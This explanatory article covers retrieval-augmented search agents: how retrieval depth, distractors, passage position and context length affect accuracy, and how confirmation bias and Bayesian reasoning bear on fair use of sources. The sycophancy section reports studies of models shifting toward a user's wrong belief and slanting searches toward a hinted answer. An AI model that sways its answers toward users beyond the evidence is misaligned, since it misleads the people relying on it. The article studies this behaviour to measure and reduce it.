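# When more retrieved evidence makes tool-using language models reason worse

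## How language models search, and what fair use of sources requires

A language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Training gives the model a large stock of facts, which researchers call its parametric knowledge. This knowledge goes out of date, and a model that answers from it alone cannot show where a fact came from. Many assistants therefore send a query to a search engine before they answer, then write with the retrieved documents as part of their input.

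Retrieving more documents does not always improve a model's answer. The model may trust a misleading page, count one claim several times because several pages copied it, or look mainly for pages that agree with what the user has suggested. To judge such a system, we need to know the steps by which a document comes to affect the answer, and we need a standard for what a fair reader would conclude from the same documents.

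### From retrieved passages to search agents

In the basic technique, retrieval-augmented generation, a search system places documents in the model's input and the model uses them to answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) addressed a weakness of the models of the time, which stored facts but could not use them precisely, give their origin or update them. Lewis and Perez joined a trained model to an outside store of text that it could consult. The combined models beat models without such a store on three question-answering tasks and wrote more specific and more factual text.

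In the simplest version, the system searches once, places a handful of passages next to the question, and prompts the model to reply. A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next words, and in this version the model does not control what the context contains.

A search agent has a great deal of say. It is a language model that writes its own queries, chooses which results to open and decides when to answer. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) gives a compact description of the loop. At step t the agent works from a history

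H(t) = (q, a₀, d₀, a₁, d₁, …, a(t−1), d(t−1)),

where q is the question, each a is an action the agent took and each d is the set of documents that came back. From this history the agent picks its next action. If it searches, the engine's top-ranked documents join the history and the loop continues. If it answers, the loop ends.

In this description the history keeps everything, so a page fetched at step two still influences the query at step nine. Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Question's Gambit* that an agent whose early searches cover only part of the question can therefore settle on an incomplete idea and pursue it in later turns. Besides searching and answering, their agent can preview a result, read it in full or page through a long document, and it must finish within 900 seconds. Systems that write whole reports add steps before and after the search. The survey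 *Deep Research* (2025) divides their work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report.

### One question, followed through a search

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) begins with an employee asking the company's search assistant to check a refund rule because the assistant has already got it wrong. Suppose the assistant said customers have thirty days, which matches an old policy page, but the current policy gives them fourteen.

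The agent first writes a query. If it searches for "thirty-day refund policy", the query contains its old answer, and an engine that ranks pages by shared words will favour the old page. The query "refund deadline" could match either page. When questions are complicated, agents also tend to pack several clues into one query and get back pages that match only some of them.

The search engine then returns a list of documents, usually showing each one's title and a short preview. A document is surfaced when it appears in this list. In the agent runs of Pagadala and colleagues, each search listed five results with 500-character previews, so the agent would not have seen a policy page ranked sixth without searching again.

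The agent chooses which documents on the list to open in full. Opening documents uses up its limited tool budget. Pagadala and colleagues allowed 20 rounds of tool use, while Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, allowed as few as three calls, including searches, in one experiment. An agent that opens the old policy first and finds its own answer there may well stop looking.

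An agent can open a page without receiving all of its text. The tool in the Pagadala experiments cut pages off at 6,000 characters. If the fourteen-day clause comes after that point in a policy document, the log will show that the agent opened the right page, even though the clause never entered its context. Anyone auditing such a system therefore has to check the text the model received as well as the list of opened pages.

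With both policies in context, the model still has to notice the dates, work out that one policy replaced the other, and give up the answer it wrote a few lines earlier. Then it must commit to an answer, but it may instead keep searching until the budget runs out, name both deadlines, or abstain, which means declining to commit. Even when Pagadala and colleagues placed the decisive passage in the context of an agent built on the model Nemotron at the start of the search, the agent used up its budget and returned no answer in 19 of 51 episodes.

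How often does each stage fail? Hamidi Rad and colleagues traced the errors of one strong agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Their questions came from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 hard questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. For each question the benchmark marks the gold documents, the ones that contain the correct answer. The agent got 79 questions wrong:

| Where the gold documents dropped out | Questions | Share of errors |
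|---|---|---|
| No gold document surfaced | 3 | 3.8% |
| Surfaced, but the agent never looked at the preview | 44 | 55.7% |
| Previewed, but the agent never opened or cited it | 9 | 11.4% |
| Opened or cited, and the answer was still wrong | 23 | 29.1% |

This agent almost never failed because its search missed the right document. In two-thirds of the errors, the engine listed at least one gold document but the agent read none. The count assigns each question to the earliest stage at which every gold document had dropped out, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have answered correctly if it had read further. The proportions also apply only to this set-up. In earlier reference runs on the same benchmark, OpenAI's o3 model with a keyword engine surfaced only 61.7% of the gold documents, against 98.1% here, and an agent like that fails far more often at the search stage, at the top of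 the table.

On the 44 questions where the agent never looked at the preview of a gold document, the previews may have ranked too low, the agent may have been short of time, or it may have favoured results that suited an answer it already had. Psychologists call this last tendency confirmation bias, and have studied it in experiments on people for sixty years.

### Confirmation bias and selective exposure in people

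In the best-known experiment, reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule. To discover it, the students wrote down further sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them after every set whether it conformed. He asked them to announce a rule only when highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Students who thought of a narrower rule, such as "going up in twos", could try 8, 10, 12, hear that it conformed, and keep trying similar sets without learning that they were wrong.

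The six students who announced the correct rule at their first attempt had tried an average of eight sets, compared with fewer than four for those whose first announcement was wrong. They had also done more to test their own ideas. For every set that agreed with the reasons they had written down, they tried 1.79 that did not, compared with 0.24 among the students who went wrong. When students were told that a rule was wrong, their next set still fitted that rule in just over half of cases.

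Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that this behaviour reflects a positive test strategy rather than a wish to be right. People examine cases in which they expect the rule to hold. Whether that is a mistake depends on how their guess relates to the true rule. Wason's rule, that the numbers increase, was broader than the typical guess, that they go up in twos, so no positive test could fail. If the true rule were "consecutive even numbers" and the guess were "going up in twos", only positive tests could expose the error, as 1, 3, 5 would by fitting the guess but breaking the rule. When the guess and the true rule only partly overlap, the error can be exposed by testing either cases expected to fit the rule or cases expected to break it.

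Klayman and Ha also describe a variant by Tweney and colleagues in which participants succeeded much more often. The experimenter labeled each set DAX or MED instead of saying yes or no. Participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated the two labels as two hypotheses and looked for positive examples of each.

The same logic applies to a search engine. Typing a suspected answer into the query is a positive test, and it works well when a search for a wrong answer would find no supporting pages. It works poorly in a collection such as the open web, which has pages supporting almost any answer.

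Language models show the pattern in Wason's own task. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, ran it on eleven model configurations from 2024 and 2025. Without special instructions, all eleven proposed more sets that agreed with their current guess than sets that clashed with it. The ratio of clashing to agreeing sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often, though the link is loose. When Alibaba's Qwen3-14B reasoned at length before each move, its success rate rose from 23% to 34% while its ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.19. Jhaveri and colleagues also kept to Wason's design, in which the hidden rules are mostly broad, and Klayman and Ha expect positive tests to mislead when rules are broad.

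*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) reviews the psychological work and defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to a belief or hypothesis one already has. Because the definition includes seeking evidence, the bias could affect what an agent queries and which results it opens, as well as how it weighs them. Nickerson contrasts people with confirmation bias, who build a one-sided case without noticing, with a lawyer, who does so knowingly. The review also separates a motivated form, in which people protect a belief they care about, from an unmotivated form, in which they test hypotheses in a lopsided way even with nothing at stake, as Wason's students did in the number puzzle.

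Research on selective exposure examines how people choose what to read. In the standard experiment, participants state a view or make a decision, then choose what to read from a list of titles or abstracts, much like a page of search results. Typically, half the items support their side and half oppose it. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled such studies and found a moderate preference for agreeable material (d = 0.36, or a little over a third of a standard deviation). A later review, *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, translates this into 1.92 supporting items sought for each opposing one.

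People's preference for material that supported their view weakened when they had just received such support, when they felt confident in the view, and when the issue did not involve their values. It reversed when opposing material was useful for a goal. People who expect to debate, for example, want to know the other side's arguments. Some one-sided reading therefore reflects the task rather than the reader, as it does when a user asks an agent for the best arguments in favour of a proposal.

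### Sycophancy, and why behaviour rarely reveals a motive

Sycophancy is agreeing with the user more than the facts allow. It requires a user with a view, whereas confirmation bias can favour a hypothesis from any source. The two coincide when the user supplies the hypothesis, but a model that keeps defending its own earlier answer against a user's doubts shows confirmation bias without sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats factual sycophancy as a failure of vigilance, in which a model moves towards the user's belief by more than that belief's value as evidence justifies. The paper distinguishes this from excessive praise for a user's work and excessive approval of a user's moral or personal judgments, since fixing one may not fix the others.

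Some movement toward a user's view is reasonable, because users often know things. Someone who asks whether a relative was born in 1931, for example, is more likely to be right about the year than a random guess. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) account for this in *BASIL* with two measures. One estimates the sycophantic shift after allowing for a rational response to what the user has said, and the other estimates how far that shift pulls a model away from consistent updating. They found sycophantic shifts across several models, but the damage depended on whether a model generally moves too far or too little on new information. For most models that move too far, sycophancy clearly increased the error.

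Xiao and Yu tested whether a hint can slant an agent's search. They asked agents questions about invented people and events, such as who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". They ran each question twice over the same documents, once without a hint and once with one, meaning a candidate answer stated in the conversation before the evidence. In this example, the user tentatively but wrongly believed that the author was Maren Corvane and asked the agent to check. Because only the hint changed between runs, this paired comparison can establish that the hint caused a difference. With some models, the wrong hint reduced how often the agent found counter-evidence, meaning documents that support the right answer over the hinted one.

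At least three mechanisms would produce that result. The agent may have copied "Maren Corvane" from the user's message into its query, and a keyword engine then returned pages containing that name. It may have trusted the user and looked for the source of the user's belief. Or it may have adopted the belief and avoided pages that might contradict it. Xiao and Yu say that their results fit confirmation bias, trust in the user and sycophancy, and that a preference for supporting pages and repetition of the user's words are mixed together in their query logs.

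The echo is the least dramatic of these explanations and should be ruled out first. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (Du, 2025) argues, without measurements, that a program built to continue text in keeping with what precedes it will tend to continue a slanted prompt in a slanted way, with no aim of pleasing anyone. The collection can also be one-sided before an agent searches it. Hart and colleagues cite an old finding that much of people's one-sided reading in daily life comes from surroundings where agreeable material predominates. An agent searching a company's archive of its own press releases is in the same position.

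Better experiments can narrow the possible explanations. If a hint uses words that don't appear in the documents, echo is less likely. Placing the same sentence once in the user's turn and once in the model's own isolates the effect of the speaker, but speaker and wording easily change together. Pagadala and colleagues compared a model stating an answer flatly with a user who was certain of the answer and asked for confirmation. They note that this comparison cannot separate the effect of who spoke from the effect of how they spoke. Motive in the full sense is even harder to establish. Psychologists can ask people how attached they feel to an opinion, but a model's description of its own reasons is another output that needs explaining.

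This distinction affects which repair will work. Rewriting the agent's queries may be enough if they echo the user's claim, but it won't help if the agent reads good evidence against the claim and still gives the user's word too much weight.

### Bayes' rule as the standard

"Too much weight" presupposes a right amount. Bayes' rule gives one, and in its odds form it takes only multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

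Odds of 3 to 1 for answer A over answer B mean that A is three times as probable as B, which gives A a probability of 75% if one of the two must be true. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if A is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if B is true. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

Nickerson calls evidence more diagnostic the further its likelihood ratio is from 1. He reports that people often consider only the numerator, how well an observation fits the idea they favour, and forget the denominator, how well it would fit the rival. The psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom, whom Nickerson cites, thought this omission explained much of what is called confirmation bias.

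Ratios from several pieces of evidence multiply if the pieces are independent, meaning that one piece does not help predict another once the true answer is known. The product is the same in any order, so a fair reader's conclusion does not depend on which page came first.

Suppose five pages bear on a question. Three support answer A, but all three copy a single report. The other two support answer B and rest on separate investigations. Assume the odds start even and each independent report multiplies them by 3 in favour of the answer it supports. A then gets a factor of 3 and B gets 3 × 3 = 9, so the odds are 9 to 3, or 3 to 1, for B. A reader who counts every page as an independent report gives A a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 against 9 for B, and wrongly arrives at odds of 3 to 1 for A.

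The example assumes that the copying pages checked nothing. If their editors made some effort to verify the report, each copy carries a little weight of its own. With three copies, each copy's weight would have to exceed the cube root of 3, about 1.44, for A to overtake B. Language models often respond to repetition alone, so reading pages fairly includes tracing them to their origin.

The next calculation concerns the query. Suppose an agent searches for "evidence that supplement X improves sleep". A query so worded will nearly always find something. Say it returns a supporting page with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.8 if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio of one supporting page is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. Three such pages, from three independent searches of this kind, give

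1.125 × 1.125 × 1.125 ≈ 1.42,

so even odds become 1.42 to 1, a probability of about 59%. A reader who takes each page for an independent report worth 3 gets 27 to 1, or 96%. The pages look identical in both cases. The difference lies in how the agent came by them, which the pages themselves do not show.

An empty result from the same query would tell far more. A search of this kind fails with probability 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so one failure halves the odds, and it takes six supporting pages to make up for it. Agents that discard fruitless searches and keep the successful ones are throwing away their best evidence. (The arithmetic covers only the bare fact that a supportive page turned up. A page that describes a large, well-run trial brings evidence of its own, which needs its own ratio.)

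In the extreme case, a source selects examples that fit a hypothesis, regardless of whether it is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models this case with a person who consults a chatbot. The chatbot provides examples that fit the person's idea, and the person grows more confident because they take the examples for independent observations. The person in this model reasons perfectly and has no wish to be proved right. Their only error is about where the examples came from. A search agent can make the same error by itself when it reads the results of its own leading query.

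In the last calculation, a customer believes that the refund period is thirty days. Customers who say such things are right somewhat more often than chance, so the guess is worth 1.5 to 1. From even odds, that raises the probability to 60%, and a model with no other evidence may reasonably favor the customer's answer. The agent then opens the current policy, which is worth 20 to 1 against thirty days. The combined odds are 1.5 / 20, or about 13 to 1 against, which leaves the guess with a probability of 7%. A model that still gives the two answers equal probability is treating the customer's remark as if it were worth 20 to 1. That weight could be right for a remark from the lawyer who drafted the policy last week, but not for one from a customer who has merely repeated the guess more firmly, because repeating a claim adds hardly more evidence than copying a page does.

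Real sources do not come with such numbers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* notes that the quantities in Bayes' rule are usually unknown in ordinary conversation and that models' responses often depart from the rule, so it uses the rule to judge whether a change of answer was warranted, not to describe what models do. Rough comparisons are still possible. A signed policy should outweigh a tentative guess whether it is worth 20 to 1 or 200 to 1.

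### Balance and false balance

Fair use of sources does not require giving both sides equal weight. Suppose ten independent reports bear on a claim, nine for it and one against, and each shifts the odds by a factor of 3. If the odds start even, they end at 3 to the eighth power, or 6,561 to 1, in favour. An answer that presents one report from each side and describes the question as open misrepresents the evidence as badly as one that counts copies of a report as independent evidence. This is false balance, the equal treatment of two positions with very unequal support.

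Nickerson describes impartial evaluation as seeking evidence on all sides of a question, assessing it as objectively as one can, and drawing the conclusion that the evidence as a whole seems to require. Fairness depends on how a model searches for and weighs evidence, so a fair process can lead to a one-sided conclusion when the question is settled, such as whether vaccines cause autism. Reaching that conclusion doesn't show that the model is biased.

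A popular remedy is to tell an agent to retrieve the same number of sources for each side. This can help, because it makes the agent look where it otherwise might not. But an agent can find three pages for and three against nearly any claim, true or false, so the even count has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence either way. The claim has to be judged by what the pages contain and where that information came from.

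Declining to choose an answer can still be the correct response to what an agent has read. In one logged run from Xiao and Yu's experiments, Anthropic's model Haiku 4.5 had to find out who directed a fictional symposium in 2003. It used its three permitted calls to search once and open two pages, one naming Maren Morrow and the other naming Ines Ashdown. It then reported that the sources conflicted. Ashdown was the right answer, and the collection held three documents supporting Ashdown and two supporting Morrow. But the model had read only two short pages of apparently equal weight, so treating the two names as equally likely was defensible. Scoring the run simply as wrong would attribute the failure to how the model weighed the evidence, when a larger call budget might have prevented it.

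Asking people which answers seem fairer will not settle such cases. Nickerson reports a study by Baron in which many participants, asked to judge the quality of arguments, rated one-sided arguments above two-sided ones. A rater with that preference would reward a confident answer that left out the opposing evidence, whether or not the evidence justified the confidence. A fair answer to the employee's question about refunds gives fourteen days without hedging and mentions the old page to explain where the thirty-day figure came from.

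## Choosing how much to retrieve

The builder of a search system has to set the retrieval depth, the number of results each search returns. A deeper search is more likely to return a page that contains the answer. It also gives the model more to read, much of it from distractors, which are documents that look relevant but do not help answer the question. Adding documents can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on which effect is larger.

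An invented example shows how accuracy can rise and then fall. Let R be the chance that the retrieved documents contain the answer, and let u be the chance that the model answers correctly when they do. If the model never answers correctly otherwise, its accuracy is R × u.

| Documents | R: answer present | u: correct if present | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 75% | 92% | 69.0% |
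| 20 | 88% | 85% | 74.8% |
| 100 | 95% | 72% | 68.4% |

Going from 20 documents to 100 multiplies R by 1.08 and u by 0.85, so accuracy drops by about 6 points. Adding documents improves accuracy only while R grows by a larger factor than u shrinks. Because R cannot exceed 100%, its growth must slow, and a steady decline in u will eventually outweigh it. If a model reads 100 documents as well as it reads five, accuracy levels off without falling.

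Real models can also answer some questions without retrieval, so retrieval depth matters most for the questions they can't. If a model gets a share g of questions right when the documents lack the answer, its accuracy becomes R × u + (1 − R) × g, and each extra point of R adds only u − g points. With u at 85% and g at 50%, raising R from 88% to 95% adds about 2.5 points, compared with about 6 when g is 0.

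### Accuracy curves in 2024

Leng, Havens and colleagues (2024) measured curves of this kind for 20 models in *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models*. They varied the context from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The questions concerned software documentation, company financial reports and Wikipedia articles. A search system split the documents into 512-token passages and filled the available space with the best matches. The table shows the accuracy of three models alongside recall, the share of the relevant material that the search retrieved, averaged here over the three question sets.

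| Context (tokens) | Passages | Recall | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 49.6% | 46.7% | 46.6% | 44.5% |
| 8,000 | 13 | 80.0% | 72.1% | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| 16,000 | 29 | 85.3% | 75.2% | 66.4% | 62.3% |
| 32,000 | 61 | 91.4% | 75.9% | 62.2% | 59.4% |
| 64,000 | 125 | 94.7% | 76.9% | 58.5% | 58.7% |
| about 125,000 | 253 | 97.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 42.6% |

All three models gained a lot from the first 29 passages. GPT-4 then lost 21 points while recall rose by 12, ending slightly below its score with a single passage. GPT-4o, released a few months later, stayed level. Most of the open models stopped improving after 16,000 or 32,000 tokens.

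Some of the decline had causes other than misreading. With long inputs, Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer and cited copyright, Mixtral repeated a single Chinese character, and DBRX summarised the passages instead of answering the question. These failures lower accuracy just as wrong answers do, but retrieving better documents won't fix them.

The useful number of passages also varied with the collection. Five passages gave 99.2% recall on the Wikipedia questions but only 28.7% on the financial reports, where recall kept growing until the search returned 189 passages. A number copied from one system to another can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

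These curves can't show why accuracy falls, because each added passage lengthens the input, may mislead the model, and may leave the useful passage further from the question. An experiment has to change one of these factors and hold the others constant to tell their effects apart.

### Length without distraction

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems that models usually solve and inserted filler between the evidence and the question in each. The tasks were adding three numbers from a list of fifty, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and short programming exercises. The researchers ran the full set of tests on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

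They also checked that the models could still find the evidence, by asking them in a separate run to copy it out word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama copied 97% of the multiple-choice problems exactly, the same share as without filler. Its accuracy on them nevertheless fell by 24.2 points. (The check is less clean on the addition task, where exact copying fell by 17 points.)

The filler in that test was essays, which might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Next they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, which left only the distance between evidence and question. Finally they put the spaces at the start, with the evidence directly before the question. The table shows how many points Llama lost at 30,000 tokens.

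| Filler | Addition | School mathematics | Multiple choice | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays in between | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 47.6 |
| Spaces in between | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 31.7 |
| Masked text in between | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 50.0 |
| Spaces before the evidence | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 18.3 |

The masked text cannot have distracted the model, so the losses in that row must have another cause. Moving the evidence next to the question cut the loss on addition from 48 points to 20, which suggests that distance accounts for part of the loss and total length for the rest. Du and colleagues link the loss to the positions a model is trained on. On this account, training rarely requires a model to combine pieces of text 30,000 tokens apart.

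Larger commercial models did better. With 30,000 spaces in between, GPT-4o lost nothing on addition, 7.0 points on school mathematics, 1.0 on multiple choice and 3.1 on programming. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school mathematics. A Claude Sonnet model lost 67.6 points on multiple choice but only 6.0 on school mathematics. The multiple-choice prompt required a bare option number, so the drop may have more to do with answer format than reasoning. Ordinary prompts don't contain 30,000 blank spaces, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to ordinary use. The experiment does show that length alone can harm some models' performance.

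Du and colleagues tried a remedy whose results support the same explanation. They had the model copy out the relevant evidence, then answer from a new, short prompt containing only that copy. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added, Mistral's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o, tested on a different benchmark, gained at most 4 points.

### Distractors at a fixed length

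To measure what a misleading passage does, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, kept the number of passages at five and changed only how misleading one of them was. They first needed a score for a single passage. They showed a model the question and one passage without the answer, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't help. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

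distracting effect = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE"

A hard distractor scores above 0.8 and a weak one below 0.2. If a model is asked when a bridge opened, it should ignore a weak distractor, such as a passage about the architect's childhood, but it may well take a date from a hard one, such as a passage about a neighbouring bridge.

With one useful passage and four weak distractors, Qwen 2.5 7B answered about 80% of questions correctly. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by about 6 points when the hard one was in the middle and about 7 when it was last. Because the length hardly changed, the drop must be due to the content of that one passage.

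Hard distractors are common. For more than 60% of questions, the top ten results from a semantic search included at least one. Better search systems returned more useful passages but also more misleading ones, since both resemble the question. Cuconasu and colleagues also found that the worst distractors tend to rank near the top, while passages further down barely distract the model. Retrieving 10 passages instead of 50 therefore shortens the input but keeps most of the hard distractors.

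### Position in the text

The best-known account of context overload concerns the position of the useful passage. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each prompt held 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The researchers changed only where that passage appeared in the list, so any change in accuracy had to come from its position.

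Models did best when the useful passage was at the beginning or end, and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of questions correctly when given only the useful passage and 56.1% when given no passages. When the useful passage was in the worst positions among 20 or 30, the model did worse than with no passages at all. Liu and colleagues also tested ordinary retrieval, where the search might not find the answer. Going from 20 passages to 50 raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude 1.3, although recall was still rising.

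Builders responded by moving the top-ranked results to the beginning and end of the list. Cuconasu and colleagues tested whether this works on real search results, which may contain several useful passages or none, and often contain a hard distractor. They found that hard distractors also do the most damage at the beginning and end. Passages in those positions have more influence whether they are useful or misleading, and because both kinds rank high, the reordering moves both there.

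In a comparison of five ways of arranging the top five passages, Qwen 2.5 7B scored between 68.5% and 71.7%, and Llama 3.3 70B between 74.3% and 75.5%. None of the arrangements differed significantly from shuffling. So with five or ten passages and short factual questions, the order of the passages isn't worth much of a builder's time. The result may not hold when a useful passage is one of two hundred. It also applies only to text already in the context, not to the order of a results list from which an agent chooses what to open.

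### How far the problem has shrunk

Strong models can now find plainly worded facts in very long texts. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) hid two facts among thousands of unrelated one-sentence facts and asked a question that required both. The texts ran from 10,000 to a million characters (roughly 200,000 tokens). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of questions correctly at every length, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered between 93% and 100% correctly up to 700,000 characters. Three years earlier, GPT-3.5-Turbo had trouble with 20 short passages.

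Evidence that shares no words with the question remains harder for models to find. In an example from NoLiMa, a benchmark built to test this, a book says that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is who cannot eat brandade. To answer, the model has to know that brandade contains fish. On long NoLiMa texts, Claude Sonnet and Gemini models scored between 9 and 19 points higher when Banerjee and colleagues asked them to cite the lines behind their answer, so they had evidently been missing answers they were able to find.

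*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tests a technique that changes how a model tracks the position of words. The technique made almost no difference to Qwen3's scores on finding planted sentences, which were already at least 96%. On NoLiMa, it raised average accuracy by 9.0 to 17.6 points for all four models tested.

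Results at still greater lengths are harder to interpret. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested reasoning over networks of linked facts in contexts of 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, though an 11-point decline would matter if it were real. The comparison also can't detect any decline that occurs below 200,000 tokens, the shortest length tested.

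Some failures that look like overload depend on how the text is formatted. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Claude Haiku recalled facts from 128,000 tokens of plain text with 38.3% accuracy. In the three other formats tested, it reached 82% to 87% at the same length. Trying another format takes much less work than redesigning a search system, so a builder who sees accuracy drop sharply as the input gets longer should try it early.

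For questions that need several facts, retrieving too little can now do more harm than retrieving too much. Banerjee and colleagues tested models on 50 questions about a collection of 609 news articles, each requiring two to four facts from different articles. The ten passages retrieved for each question included at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but every needed fact for only 19%. Given those passages, GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly, Sonnet 4.5 answered 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. When the models received every article with a needed fact, along with 20 irrelevant articles, those figures rose to 86%, 82% and 78%.

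That comparison shows that all three models could handle 20 irrelevant articles, and that missing facts hurt their performance more than surplus text did. It doesn't show that models read long texts better than short ones, because only one condition was guaranteed to contain the evidence.

### Long searches

In a long search, an agent's history fills up with old results and its own notes on what failed. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four large open models, including GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5-397B. As searches grew longer, accuracy fell sharply, and more searches ended with the agent giving up or offering a wrong answer marked as unverified. This happened well before the context was full.

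Harder questions take longer to search, so longer searches would be less accurate even if length did no harm. Xia and colleagues partly accounted for this by comparing searches with a similar share of fruitless steps, and found that the longer ones still tended to fail in this way more often. They also intervened directly by deleting all search results except those from the latest three turns. On BrowseComp-Plus, this raised GLM-4.7's accuracy from 65.6% to 80.2% and Qwen3.5's from 72.0% to 78.3%.

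GLM-4.7 also made almost twice as many tool calls after the change (28.2 per question, up from 15.5), so some of its gain comes from extra searching. Overload can make an agent stop too soon, which a test on a fixed set of passages would not show.

### From five results per search to twenty

Agents usually see only a few results at a time. The baseline agents in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) receive five per search. *QRAE* (2026) describes three agents that receive five or ten, but the number of results alone is a poor guide to how much text reaches the model, because the previews differ widely in length. One agent gets five previews of up to 512 tokens and another gets ten of up to 256, so both read at most 2,560 tokens per query. The third gets ten summaries of no more than 180 characters each.

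Pagadala and colleagues tested a larger step, from five results per search to twenty. They ran two agents, built on Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, on the same 100 questions at both depths, with a wrong answer already in the conversation. With previews of 500 characters, the deeper setting could add up to 7,500 characters to every search. These are the average changes across both agents, in percentage points:

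| Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of gold documents | +8.6 | 3.4 to 14.0 |
| Runs that opened a gold document | −1.0 | −7.0 to 5.0 |
| Correct answers | +0.5 | −5.0 to 6.0 |

A 95% interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For recall, the whole range lies above zero, so the deeper search found more gold documents. For accuracy, the range runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 6, so the experiment detected neither a gain nor a loss, and it can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

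In the study's main runs, with five results and a wrong hint, Qwen3.5 answered 26% of questions correctly at a recall of 51.4%, and Nemotron answered 19% at 31.4%, or about half a point of accuracy for each point of recall. If the newly surfaced documents were as useful as the earlier ones, 8.6 more points of recall would raise accuracy by 4 or 5 points. That gain lies inside the interval, so a test of this size could easily miss it. Rerunning Qwen3.5 without changes moved its accuracy from 29% to 25%. Narrowing the interval to 2 points on either side would require about 750 questions, nearly the whole benchmark.

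The middle row of the table suggests why accuracy may have stayed flat. The searches listed more gold documents, but the agents opened no more of them. This fits the error counts of Hamidi Rad and colleagues, where agents most often failed because they never looked at a listed document's preview. The agents may therefore have left the extra results unread rather than been overloaded by them. But previews can also contain an answer, so the number of opened pages isn't enough to confirm this.

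The agents also differed in a way the average does not show. At the greater depth, Qwen3.5 gave the hinted wrong answer 7 points more often (interval 0 to 15), and Nemotron gave it 12 points less often (interval 3 to 21). Pagadala and colleagues treat these figures as exploratory. They also note that an agent with more results may write different queries and stop at a different time, so the experiment compares two settings of a whole system and cannot isolate the effect of 15 extra documents.

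### Setting the depth for a particular system

A builder needs a set of questions with known answers and known sources, taken from the collection the system will actually search. The builder then runs the questions with, say, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 retrieved documents and plots recall and accuracy on the same graph. Accuracy with no documents provides a floor, and accuracy with only the documents that contain the answer provides a ceiling. For GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023, these were 56.1% and 88.3%.

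If recall and accuracy are both still rising, the search should go deeper. Once recall levels off, further results add only cost and risk. If recall rises but accuracy doesn't, the builder should check the logs to see whether the agent opened the new documents, because retrieving more won't help if the agent doesn't read them. If accuracy falls while recall holds steady or rises, that suggests overload. For questions that need several facts, recall should count a question as covered only when the results contain every needed fact. Otherwise a builder may see 82% recall and stop at a depth where the model has everything it needs for only 19% of questions.

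The builder has to hold length constant to find out whether the extra documents hurt accuracy through their content or their length. Suppose a system answers 70% of questions correctly with five documents and 62% with twenty. A third run uses the same five documents, padded with unrelated passages to the length of twenty. If accuracy stays near 70%, the content of the extra documents is misleading the model, and better filtering should help. If accuracy drops to 62%, length is the cause, and the builder should try shorter excerpts or have the model copy out the evidence before it answers. Ordinary unrelated text is better padding than blank spaces because real searches don't return blank spaces.

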